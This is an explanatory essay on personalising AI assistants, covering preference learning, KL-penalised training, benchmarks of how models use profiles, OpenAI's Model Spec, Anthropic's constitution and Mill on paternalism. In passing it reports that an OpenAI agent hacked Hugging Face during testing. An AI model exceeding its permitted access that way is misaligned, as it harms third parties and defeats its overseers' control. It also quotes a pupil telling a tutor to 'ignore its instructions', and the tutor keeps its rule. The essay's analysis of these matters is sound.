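Designers can also leave out the possibility that a preference changes. The counting rule assumes that each user has one fixed share of meat evenings. If a user of the Beta(18, 2) planner eats meat for 100 evenings and then becomes a vegetarian, it takes 117 meatless requests to bring the mean below one half. With the weaker prior, it still takes 102. Discounting old evidence by shrinking both counts by 10% before adding each new evening reduces this to seven. But such a planner also quickly discards evidence of stable preferences, such as when the user spends a fortnight cooking for someone else.

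### Dinners the assistant never offers

A meal planner that never suggests lentils gets no evidence about how much its user would like them. Its estimate stays where the designer set it unless the user mentions lentils, and many users won't, because they keep whatever the default gives them.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts. If she always plays the machine that has paid best so far, she may never find out that another pays better. To find out, she has to spend some money on machines that look worse. Researchers call this exploration, and playing the best-looking machine exploitation.

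Suppose a meal planner has learned that a user enjoys chicken dinners seven times out of ten. Some users like lentil dinners nine times out of ten, and others only two times out of ten. Over 100 evenings, a planner that always suggests chicken provides 70 good dinners. A second planner serves lentils for ten evenings and then sticks with whichever did better. It provides 90 good dinners for a user who loves lentils and 65 for anyone else. The trial therefore gains 20 good dinners or loses 5, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the user loves lentils is above 20%. For someone who will use the planner for only 20 evenings, the trial gains 4 or loses 5, so the chance would need to be above 56%.

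When an assistant explores by choosing an unfamiliar dish, the user may get a disappointing dinner without knowing it was an experiment. The designer can reduce this risk by having the assistant list the unfamiliar dish beside the usual one, or ask the user. For some preferences, such as avoiding nuts because of an allergy, asking is the only acceptable way to find out.

Current language models seem to ask too little. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) first asked people what an assistant should do with a preference it remembers. Three people judged each of 500 dialogues in five languages. When the user had stated a preference and nothing later cast doubt on it, 90% of the judgements favoured acting on it directly. When later remarks made it uncertain, only 8.5% did. The rest mostly favoured asking for more information, checking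 whether the preference still held, or offering options without committing to one.

Dey and colleagues then tested eight models on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. In their free replies, the models chose an acceptable strategy, as judged by people, 83% of the time for settled preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for ones the user had revised. The usual error was to keep using the old preference. A model choosing strategies at random would have scored 60% for uncertain preferences and 80% for revised ones, because Dey and colleagues counted three of their five strategies as acceptable in the first case and four in the second.

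The models could recognise a suitable reply much more often than they produced one. Given four candidate replies, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82% of the time under uncertainty. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns. General prompting didn't fix the problem. Adding worked examples, for instance, raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 points but lowered it for settled ones by 3.4, because the models became more cautious about everything. Training that rewarded models for matching people's choices in each situation worked better, raising the average score across all situations to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% for the best ordinary training method. Language models wrote the conversations and did most of the scoring, although human checks agreed with them fairly well.

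Even a correct profile can reduce the options an assistant offers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers with and without information about the user, and found that every model tested left out more of the useful options when given a profile or retrieved memories. For example, a meal planner that has recorded that its user likes chicken may stop suggesting a fish dish she would have liked more.

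### Training that ties a model to its reference model

Companies often train a chatbot in stages. A model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers as those people would. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this last stage.

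Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the chatbot can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. For a given prompt, the model that achieves the best balance between reward and penalty follows this formula:

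π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible answer, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) is its reward. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The function exp is the exponential, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values of π(y) come from computing the right-hand side for every possible answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

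Suppose that, when asked for a quick dinner idea, the reference model suggests a meatless dish with probability 0.01 and a dish with meat with probability 0.99. If a meatless answer earns d more reward than one with meat, the odds of a meatless answer after training are (0.01/0.99) × exp(d/β). The two answers are equally likely when exp(d/β) = 99, which gives d = β ln 99, or about 4.6β.

| Reward advantage of the rarer style | Its share after training if it began at 1% | Its share after training if it began at 10% |
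|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 1β | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2β | 6.9% | 45% |
| 4β | 36% | 86% |
| 4.6β | 50% | 92% |
| 6β | 80% | 98% |

Whether 4.6β is a lot depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues use a standard model of comparisons in which a reward advantage of d means people prefer the better answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Under this model, the meatless style needs to win 99% of comparisons to reach one half if β is 1, but only about 61% if β is 0.1.

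A small β therefore lets the model move further from its reference, but it creates a different problem for people in the minority. Gârbacea imagines a group of raters in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. If the reference model uses both styles equally and β is 0.1, the formula predicts that the trained model will answer directly about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that this kind of training heavily over-represents the majority view when people disagree. Changing β can't fix this for a single model with a single reward, because the two groups still want different answers.

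*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and β determines how much the evidence counts. A style that is rare in the reference model is therefore in the same position as a vegetarian using the Beta(18, 2) planner, and a style with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Rare styles may do even worse in practice, because training often samples the model's own answers, and a style with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in 100 samples. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning tasks, where rare but correct lines of reasoning stay suppressed even when training rewards them.

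The formula describes training, and it applies to each prompt separately. A model that suggests meatless dinners to 1% of strangers may suggest them almost every time the prompt includes "I'm a vegetarian". A strong tie to the reference model therefore doesn't by itself show that a user will find the assistant's behaviour hard to change. Many memory features and stored profiles use prompts in this way, saving facts about the user and adding them to later prompts without changing the model. A company can also train a small add-on for each user. Gârbacea expects that combining prompts for immediate needs with training for stable preferences will work best, because prompts can change a model's surface behaviour more easily than the way it reasons.

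### How far language models follow a profile

Language models can move very far from their defaults when the instruction is long and forceful. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-question political quiz to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat v3.1. Each model answered first without a persona and then with each of 12 personas, which were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, at three levels of intensity. The researchers put each persona in the system prompt, the text that a company places ahead of the conversation. Ten repetitions produced 63,700 answers.

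The persona accounted for about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in scores for social progress versus tradition. The choice of model accounted for under 3% of either. On average, a persona moved a model between 24 and 33 points from its starting position, on scales from 0 to 100. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona figures are high partly because they wrote the personas to span the political range. The low figure for the models is more informative, because it would have been higher if a model had stayed close to its default. A neutral persona about as long as the extreme ones moved DeepSeek by only 4 points, compared with 38 for extreme political ones, so length alone doesn't explain the shifts.

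The default still affected the results. Six of the seven models started on the left and on the progressive side, so they had further to go when given a right-wing persona. Extreme right-wing personas moved the models 52 points on average and extreme left-wing ones only 38, but the left-wing personas brought them closer to the target. The larger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models follow right-wing instructions more readily. Bućan and colleagues think the difference in starting distance may explain some earlier findings. They cite work from 2025 in which Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven models invented biographies and found a stronger response towards right-authoritarian positions than left-libertarian ones.

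The models also didn't reach some political positions. On the economic scale, five of the seven gave less left-wing answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the middle version. In further tests, the models had to combine two positions, such as left-wing economics and traditional social values. The four corner positions each model reached enclosed only 11% to 33% of the available area. The quiz may partly explain this if its questions mix economic and social issues.

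Few users write anything like these personas, which ran to between 70 and 250 words and told the model what it believed. The models also had to pick one of five fixed answers, which may have exaggerated the movement. Ordinary users are more likely to mention a preference once, while asking for something else. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether assistants use such remarks. They wrote each of 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users into a conversation in three ways: the user stated it outright, mentioned it in passing, or only gave clues to it. For each preference, they asked 16 systems directly whether they remembered it, and separately made a request that it should affect, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy.

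When the user stated a preference outright, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet all remembered it at least 99% of the time. When the preference came up in passing, GPT-4o remembered it 37% of the time, Gemini 56% and Claude 49%. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, acted on 16% of them when given the whole conversation history, and on 55% with Mem0, a memory tool that picks out short facts.

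The systems were least likely to act on preferences about health and therapy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that correctly stores a peanut allergy from an email it was asked to polish, and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. Their test may be a little harsh in other cases, because an answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's answer without any memory. That is difficult when the ordinary answer already suits the user.

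Preferences that change without the user saying so are harder still. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models six months of simulated conversation with each user and asked them which of five replies fitted the user's current preferences. One user had enjoyed Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answered her questions with questions. After becoming a chief executive she wanted direct frameworks instead, but she mentioned only the new job.

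The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five models, some among the 25, got wrong without seeing the history, which makes low scores more likely. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. They were also 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences are small, so failing to notice changed preferences explains only part of the low scores.

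Li and colleagues found clearer evidence in a smaller test of 200 questions, in which they gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. Having less to read didn't help the models, and GPT-6 Astra answered 27% of the questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, those scores rose by 22 and 11 percentage points.

An event in a user's life is not enough reason for an assistant to infer a new preference. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Only 17.5% of the 470 planned events that went ahead were followed by large changes in several of the preferences people had linked to the event. An assistant that revised its profile after every new job or house move would usually be wrong, and it would often do better to ask.

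### Telling a failure from a refusal

An assistant that keeps suggesting chicken to a vegetarian has failed to adapt. One that declines to plan a diet of 400 calories a day hasn't adapted either, but its designer may have intended that by setting a hard rule that no user can change. Counting both cases as failures would make a careful assistant look forgetful. Gârbacea wants far more personalisation, but also wants it to stop at safety limits that apply to everyone.

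Benchmarks don't always show why an assistant ignored a user's request. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (2026) sorts answers by whether they are correct and whether they fit the user's preferences. A correct answer that ignores the preferences counts as generic, and a wrong answer that fits them counts as sycophantic. This is more useful than a single score, but a meal planner that forgot the user's request and one that deliberately set it aside could both give the same generic menu.

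One way to tell a failure to adapt from a rule against adapting is to state the preference plainly and ask again. If the assistant then complies, it was probably not refusing before. The models that Dey and colleagues tested almost always followed a strategy when someone specified it, so their tendency not to ask questions looks like a failure. If the assistant still declines however the user words the request, a rule is more likely, and the designer should be able to say what it is.

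Bućan and colleagues recorded refusals separately instead of counting them as neutral answers. When they told DeepSeek that it could refuse any question, it refused 5 out of 420. Neutral answers, which might conceal a reluctance to take sides, fell from 38% without a persona to 2% with the most extreme left-wing persona. Refusal therefore explains little of what they found. They couldn't tell, though, whether a deliberate safeguard or the limits of what the models had learned kept the models from moving further left.

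The weak results for health preferences also have more than one possible explanation. A company might reasonably train its assistant not to bring up a user's medical history unprompted, and a pass-or-fail score wouldn't reveal such a policy. But an assistant could follow that policy and still respect a health preference, for example by leaving peanuts out of a recipe without mentioning anyone's allergy.

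## Which settings users may change in today's assistants

Two of the largest AI companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), publish documents that describe how their models should behave and who may change that behavior. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. When an assistant refuses a user's request, these documents can help show whether someone intended the refusal.

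Many people use these models through products built by other firms, which pay the designer for access. A firm that sells a meal-planning app, for instance, might write a page of instructions and leave everything else to a model from OpenAI. OpenAI calls such a firm a developer, and Anthropic calls it an operator.

### Five levels of authority in the Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

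| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it | Example for a meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody | Don't print a whole copyrighted book |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI | Apply extra safeguards if the user is under 18 |
| Developer | The business customer | OpenAI | Talk only about food |
| User | The user, or OpenAI as a default | The user or the business customer, by saying so | Be truthful and objective |
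| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | The user or the business customer, by saying so or through context | Don't swear |

Root and system rules are both hard rules, since no user can change them. OpenAI can vary a system rule from one product or age group to another, but it can't lift a root rule by sending the model a message. Most root rules are prohibitions, such as those against helping to cause a catastrophe or direct physical harm. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

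The two lowest levels contain most of the defaults. A user-level default changes only if someone asks. Context, such as the user's history or the style of a request, can also override a guideline.

Suppose the owner of a recipe app has told the model to provide recipes and cooking advice. A user then writes: "Talk like a pirate. Plan seven meatless dinners, print my favourite cookbook in full, tell me last night's football score, and write a one-sided speech in favour of lentils for me to read to my brother."

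Printing the cookbook would conflict with a root rule on respecting creators' rights. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business customer has told a library assistant to print any book on request. The assistant should still decline and offer a summary, and so should the meal planner. No system rule affects this request if the user is an adult. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced further principles for users aged 13 to 17, which would matter if a teenager asked for a crash diet.

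The assistant doesn't answer the football question, even though the user has plainly asked for the score, because the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. OpenAI gives a nearly identical example, in which a recipe assistant declines a request for sports news and offers cooking tips instead.

The speech is allowed because objectivity is a user-level default and the user has explicitly asked for one side of the argument. The pirate voice is also allowed, and it may include some swearing. The user never asked for swearing, but OpenAI treats a request for a realistic pirate as enough to override the guideline against it. Nothing conflicts with the meatless dinners, so the planner should plan them.

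A user who knows the Spec could predict most of this, but probably not the refusal about football. OpenAI notes that users may not know what instructions a business customer has given. A user could mistake the owner's rule for a limit of the model or a rule of OpenAI's.

### Why truthfulness needs an explicit request

OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". It could in principle have put everything except the hard rules there and let the model infer from context how truthful each user wants it to be.

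OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity are meant to anchor trust, so they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change visible.

This seems right to me as a matter of which mistakes a user can catch, though OpenAI doesn't put it that way.

 

A meal planner might infer from a user's request for twenty low-carbohydrate recipes that she would like to hear that bread is bad for her. She will notice a wrong guess about tone in the first line and can complain, but she may never find out that the planner wrongly slanted the facts, because a slanted answer about bread looks much like an accurate one. If the planner slants facts only on explicit request, people who want a slanted answer need to type just one extra sentence.

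OpenAI says it writes down so many defaults because a model rarely knows the user's full situation, and a written default makes its behaviour more predictable. A more capable model might need less guidance on some points, but OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values are right. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and people outside the company would have no specific rules to dispute.

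OpenAI limits its own paternalism more than that of its business customers. In another of its examples, a customer has set up a maths tutor that may give hints but not solutions. A pupil of about 14 tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints, so a rule meant for the pupil's own good overrides the pupil's explicit instruction.

OpenAI responds that businesses with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That is plausible for a recipe app, which a user can quickly delete. The argument is weaker for a tutor that a school has chosen, or for any restriction that users can't see. A better defence of a tutor refusing to give solutions is that the product is meant to give hints, and that pupils can get solutions elsewhere.

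### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025, in August 2026 and again on 29 October 2026. The last revision reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the text with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and concluded that the levels of authority remain fundamentally the same.

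The new text deals with paternalism more directly. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model can fail by following instructions too literally or by privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to more information or time. The model may point out that they could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have made.

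OpenAI also withdrew most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company did so because it thinks style should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences, based on feedback and context. This gives users more influence, but it depends on the model interpreting that feedback and context well. Dey and colleagues found that models often keep acting on a preference after the user has cast doubt on it, so some users will probably still have to state their preferences explicitly.

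The rules are still stricter for viewpoints. Users and business customers may explicitly ask the model to take a perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks they would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT they are a committed Democrat. If that user asks about a Supreme Court decision, ChatGPT should still present the arguments on both sides, unless the user has requested a partisan view.

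All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and can't cover every situation. In March 2026 it said it usually wrote the Spec for zero to three months ahead.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic, which published its current style of constitution in January 2026, distinguishes between itself, operators and users. Each party can adjust Claude's behaviour within the limits set by the one above. An operator can give Claude a persona, limit it to certain tasks, or expand or restrict what users may change.

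Users can change some of Claude's defaults unless the operator has ruled it out. They can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and they can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided nothing indicates they are at risk. In general, Claude should examine a request to loosen its behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful. For example, a meal planner built on Claude could start checking every recipe for nuts as soon as anyone asked, but it should examine a request to drop a warning more closely.

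Anthropic also gives users some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The first protection would partly solve the football problem, since the user would at least know to ask elsewhere.

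OpenAI says that the Spec's main audience is human, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is written primarily for Claude and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A list of levels is easier to consult when a user wants to know whether a particular setting can be changed. Judgement may work better in cases the list doesn't cover, but the user then has to predict what Claude will decide.

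### The controls in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), users can choose ChatGPT's base style and tone in its personalisation menu, and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. They can also write custom instructions that apply across conversations, and decide whether ChatGPT may use its memory of earlier chats. Some users can choose how long the model thinks before it answers.

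These controls mostly affect guidelines. OpenAI has committed to never letting personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products override anything above that level, except to comply with local law. Turning up the warmth should therefore make an answer about salt friendlier without changing the health information in it.

The designer can still change what a setting does. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time options in ChatGPT because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened a third option, Extended, by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Until then, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time, although their menu still showed the same choice.

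Users also have little control over the underlying model. OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make it more conversational, and retired several older models from ChatGPT in February. Users who liked a retired model's manner could try to recreate it with presets and custom instructions, but couldn't keep the model.

### Rules for assistants that act

Settings matter more when an assistant can spend money or send messages. A bad recipe suggestion wastes a moment of the user's time, but an assistant that orders the ingredients can't always cancel the order.

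OpenAI mainly handles these cases through an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets which parts of a task the assistant may take on, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, the hotel area and the transfers, states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and proposes a limit of $4,000 and 24 hours. The user can correct any of this. After that, the assistant must ask before going outside the scope, even if it thinks doing so would serve the user better.

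A user might tell a planner that orders groceries, "Spend up to £60 a week, never buy anything with nuts, and ask before changing shops." If the shop runs out of lentils, the planner can buy chickpeas at the same price. If the bill comes to £63, the planner asks the user before ordering. If the only substitute contains almonds, the planner leaves the item out.

Asking users to approve fewer decisions can give them more control. OpenAI warns that frequent requests for trivial approvals could teach people to confirm them automatically. In a hypothetical example, a planner makes 100 small decisions a week and five are wrong. A user who has to approve all 100 checks them less carefully and catches 30% of the errors, or 1.5 on average. If the planner instead requests approval only for the ten decisions it rates as least certain, and these include four of the errors, a user who catches 90% of the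 errors they see will stop 3.6 on average. The advantage depends on how well the planner identifies where it is likely to be wrong. If the ten requests included only one of the five errors, the user would stop just 0.9 on average.

Rules written in advance also need interpretation. Clubic describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check once and place the order if they confirm. If they order cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask, because the rule wasn't meant to cover treats for other people. Broad permission has limits as well. Suppose a user tells the assistant to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The assistant mustn't invent a death in the family. It should report that it failed and ask whether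 the user will pay.

The October 2026 revision loosened OpenAI's requirement that the assistant control and disclose the side effects of its actions, such as deleted files or unexpected spending. The requirement had been a root rule but is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no functional difference, given what users could already authorise.

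A written rule doesn't help if the assistant ignores it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI revised the guidelines after disclosing that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. A spending limit is therefore safer if the payment system also enforces it, for example with a prepaid card that holds £60.

### How far behaviour should differ between users

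In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), an early paper on this question, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed three tiers of control. The top tier would contain restrictions that apply to everyone. Below that, the company providing the model could add its own requirements, and users could tailor the model within both sets of limits. OpenAI's levels are arranged in broadly the same way.

Those tiers determine who sets a limit. A designer must also sort the behaviour itself, and a natural division is between what users may personalise freely, what they may personalise with safeguards, and what should be the same for everyone. Emoji and recipe length clearly belong in the first group, and help with building a bomb belongs in the last. Political framing, health advice and blunt criticism are harder to place.

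Political framing seems to belong in the middle group, with an explicit request as the safeguard. But a model may still adapt its framing without such a request. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five American states in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. Each participant asked the same questions from their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, which were not shown whether memory had been on, then rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

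The researchers asked each question twice in each condition so that they could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice outright recommended how to vote.

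CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a second audit, which used 167 people about a week after the election. The shift towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.07), so chance is a somewhat more plausible explanation than in the first audit. The two estimates are close, however, and together suggest a small effect, though both analyses are preliminary.

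A single answer with an effect of this size probably wouldn't change many votes, but the effect matters for the sorting because OpenAI says that objectivity should give way only to an explicit request, and nobody in the audit had made one. The explanation may be innocent. For example, ChatGPT could remember that a user has small children and so say more about childcare, which may favour one party without any change of factual stance. The user would still get a more partisan answer than they had asked for, and a rule about stated viewpoints wouldn't cover this.

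Health advice as a whole does not fit into any one of the groups. The assistant should apply the same standard of evidence for everyone but adapt its advice to each user's circumstances, because a pregnant user who asks which cheeses she can eat needs a different answer from other people. The number of warnings to include belongs in the middle group, and Anthropic's condition that there be no sign of risk is a reasonable safeguard.

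How an assistant should use personal information also depends on the audience. In another example Clubic reports, a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention dietary restrictions but leave out the pregnancy. Using a health fact to choose a restaurant is helpful, but she should decide whether to share it with her colleagues.

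Users can reasonably choose the tone of criticism, but that choice shouldn't change the verdict. OpenAI says that a user who asks for a roasting should generally get one, despite the default against abuse. If one person asks for brutal feedback on a bean stew and another asks for gentle feedback on the same stew, the assistant should tell both of them that the kidney beans haven't boiled long enough to be safe.

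Omissions make it harder to separate tone from verdict. A gentle reviewer might leave out that the stew is also bland, and it isn't obvious which of the two that changes. One workable test is whether the missing fact would change what the user does next. A user who plans to serve the stew to a friend may not mind the omission, but one who plans to open a restaurant should hear that it's bland. A request for harshness also covers only the person who made it. If a user wants an insulting review to send to his brother, his brother hasn't consented to it.

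In all these cases, sorting by whole topic works badly. The designer has to separate tone, emphasis, factual claims and the use of personal information within a single answer, and different limits may apply to each.

### Who may draw the lines

At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and dozens have contributed text. A group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The public can read and criticise it, and OpenAI says many changes have come from such feedback.

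OpenAI has also sought opinions more systematically. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The studies led to some changes, although the participants weren't yet representative of the wider public. In its release notes for September 2025, OpenAI also credits several improvements to public input from a process it calls collective alignment.

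In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

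A sample of 1,000 participants, if random, measures the share who favour a rule to within about three percentage points, which is precise enough for many purposes. Choosing whom to sample is harder, because a model used around the world has no obvious public. Americans can't speak for users in India, and a rule favoured by a worldwide majority might be wrong for both.

OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution supported by case law, in which published rules help people coordinate and any change has to be explicit. The comparison is fair as far as publication goes, but ChatGPT's users can only complain or leave if they dislike a change, whereas citizens can usually vote out the people who amend their constitution.

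An unrepresentative consultation about default settings does less damage when users can override the result. Suppose a consultation finds that 70% of people want meat in their default menus. A vegetarian can change that setting but could not change a hard rule. Companies therefore need a stronger justification for hard rules, such as preventing serious harm to other people, and public authorities have a better claim than any company to decide what counts as serious. When a default mostly affects the user, an easy and visible way to change it helps people in the minority more than a vote they would lose.

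## Is each person the best judge of their own decisions?

Giving users control over a setting makes sense if they usually know what suits them (the best-judge claim), or if they have a right to choose even when they don't (the right-to-decide claim). Philosophers and economists developed both claims long before software existed, mainly to argue about what governments may do to their citizens.

### Mill's case for leaving people alone

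John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of letting people decide for themselves in *On Liberty* (1859). In the fourth chapter, on the limits of society's authority over the individual, he argues that adults of ordinary understanding should be free to do whatever affects nobody else, or affects only people who don't mind, and should bear the consequences.

Mill argues that each person cares more about their own well-being than anyone else does, apart from people with a strong personal attachment to them, and that society's interest in any one person is small and indirect. He also argues that "the most ordinary man or woman" has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than any outsider.

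Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and Mill thinks even true ones are as likely as not to be misapplied in a particular case, because the people applying them see it only from outside.

Late in the chapter, Mill gives what he calls the strongest argument. A majority will probably be right more often than wrong about how people should treat one another, because it is judging its own interests. When it judges how someone else should live, it is at best guessing what is good for that person, and often only expressing distaste.

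Mill accepts that people make mistakes about their own lives, but he concludes that the mistakes they make after hearing advice and warnings do less harm than letting others force them into what those others think good. Suppose 100 people each choose between two savings plans, and 70 pick the one that suits them better. If the government instead put everyone in plan A, and A suited 60 of them better, the number of mistakes would rise from 30 to 40, even though the government had correctly identified the better plan for most people. Mistakes would fall only if A suited more than 70.

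Mill's premises about motive and knowledge give him good grounds for treating people as authorities on what they want and how they live, but much weaker grounds where a decision depends on medicine or arithmetic. A man with a bad back knows better than his doctor how much it hurts. He may still have no idea which exercises would help, however much he cares about the answer.

He also allows other people to offer arguments and encouragement, even when these are unwelcome. They may think the person a fool, avoid his company and warn their friends about him, but they may not compel him.

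One objection is that hardly anything a person does affects only that person. A drinker may ruin his family, and even a solitary one sets a bad example. Mill replies that society should intervene only when someone does definite damage or breaches a duty to particular people. A man who can't pay his creditors because he lived extravagantly deserves blame for not paying them, and would deserve the same blame if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Society may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but it should not punish anyone simply for being drunk. It has to tolerate vaguer harms for the sake of freedom.

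### Where Mill thought the presumption fails

Mill was more guarded in his economics. *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, treats the best-judge claim as generally sound but subject to large exceptions, which it discusses in Book V, Chapter 11.

People are generally the best judges of goods that meet a physical want or a taste, because nobody else can correct them about what they want. Mill doesn't extend this to things that improve the mind, because those who most need education tend to want it least and wouldn't know how to find it if they did. He would therefore let governments provide schools and require parents to have their children taught, as long as the state had no monopoly on teaching.

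Mill also excludes people who can't judge for themselves, such as young children. The factory laws of his day put women under some of the same restrictions as children, and he objected. He wrote that women were as capable as men of managing their own concerns, and that only their unjust social position prevented them from doing so. This exception is easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to control a group can call its members incompetent.

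Another exception covers people who try to decide irrevocably what will be best for them in the distant future. The presumption in favour of a person's judgement rests on experience, especially present experience. Staying in a job for ten years is good evidence that it suits someone if they were free to leave at any time, but not if they signed a contract at twenty to stay for life. Mill, whose most important example was marriage, wanted the law to treat such commitments with great suspicion and to release people from them when they could make a sufficient case.

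The presumption also weakens when people can act only through a manager. Shareholders can dismiss a company's directors but hardly ever do, so Mill saw little reason to expect a company to do a job better than a government department. A saver who leaves everything to a fund manager is in much the same position, as is someone who lets an assistant plan every dinner and never checks its choices. Both know themselves better than the manager or assistant does, but that knowledge no longer guides the decisions.

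Some of Mill's other cases are consistent with the claim that each person is the best judge of their own decisions. Suppose factory workers all know that they would earn about as much if everyone worked nine hours a day instead of ten. A worker who goes home early on his own will still lose a tenth of his wages, or his job. The workers may need a law to get the shorter day that each of them rightly wants.

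Henry Sidgwick, a later English philosopher who wrote a book with the same title, suspected that the exceptions would grow. He expected invention to make everyday goods more complicated, and doubted that buyers would remain better judges than the government of what they needed.

### A right to be wrong

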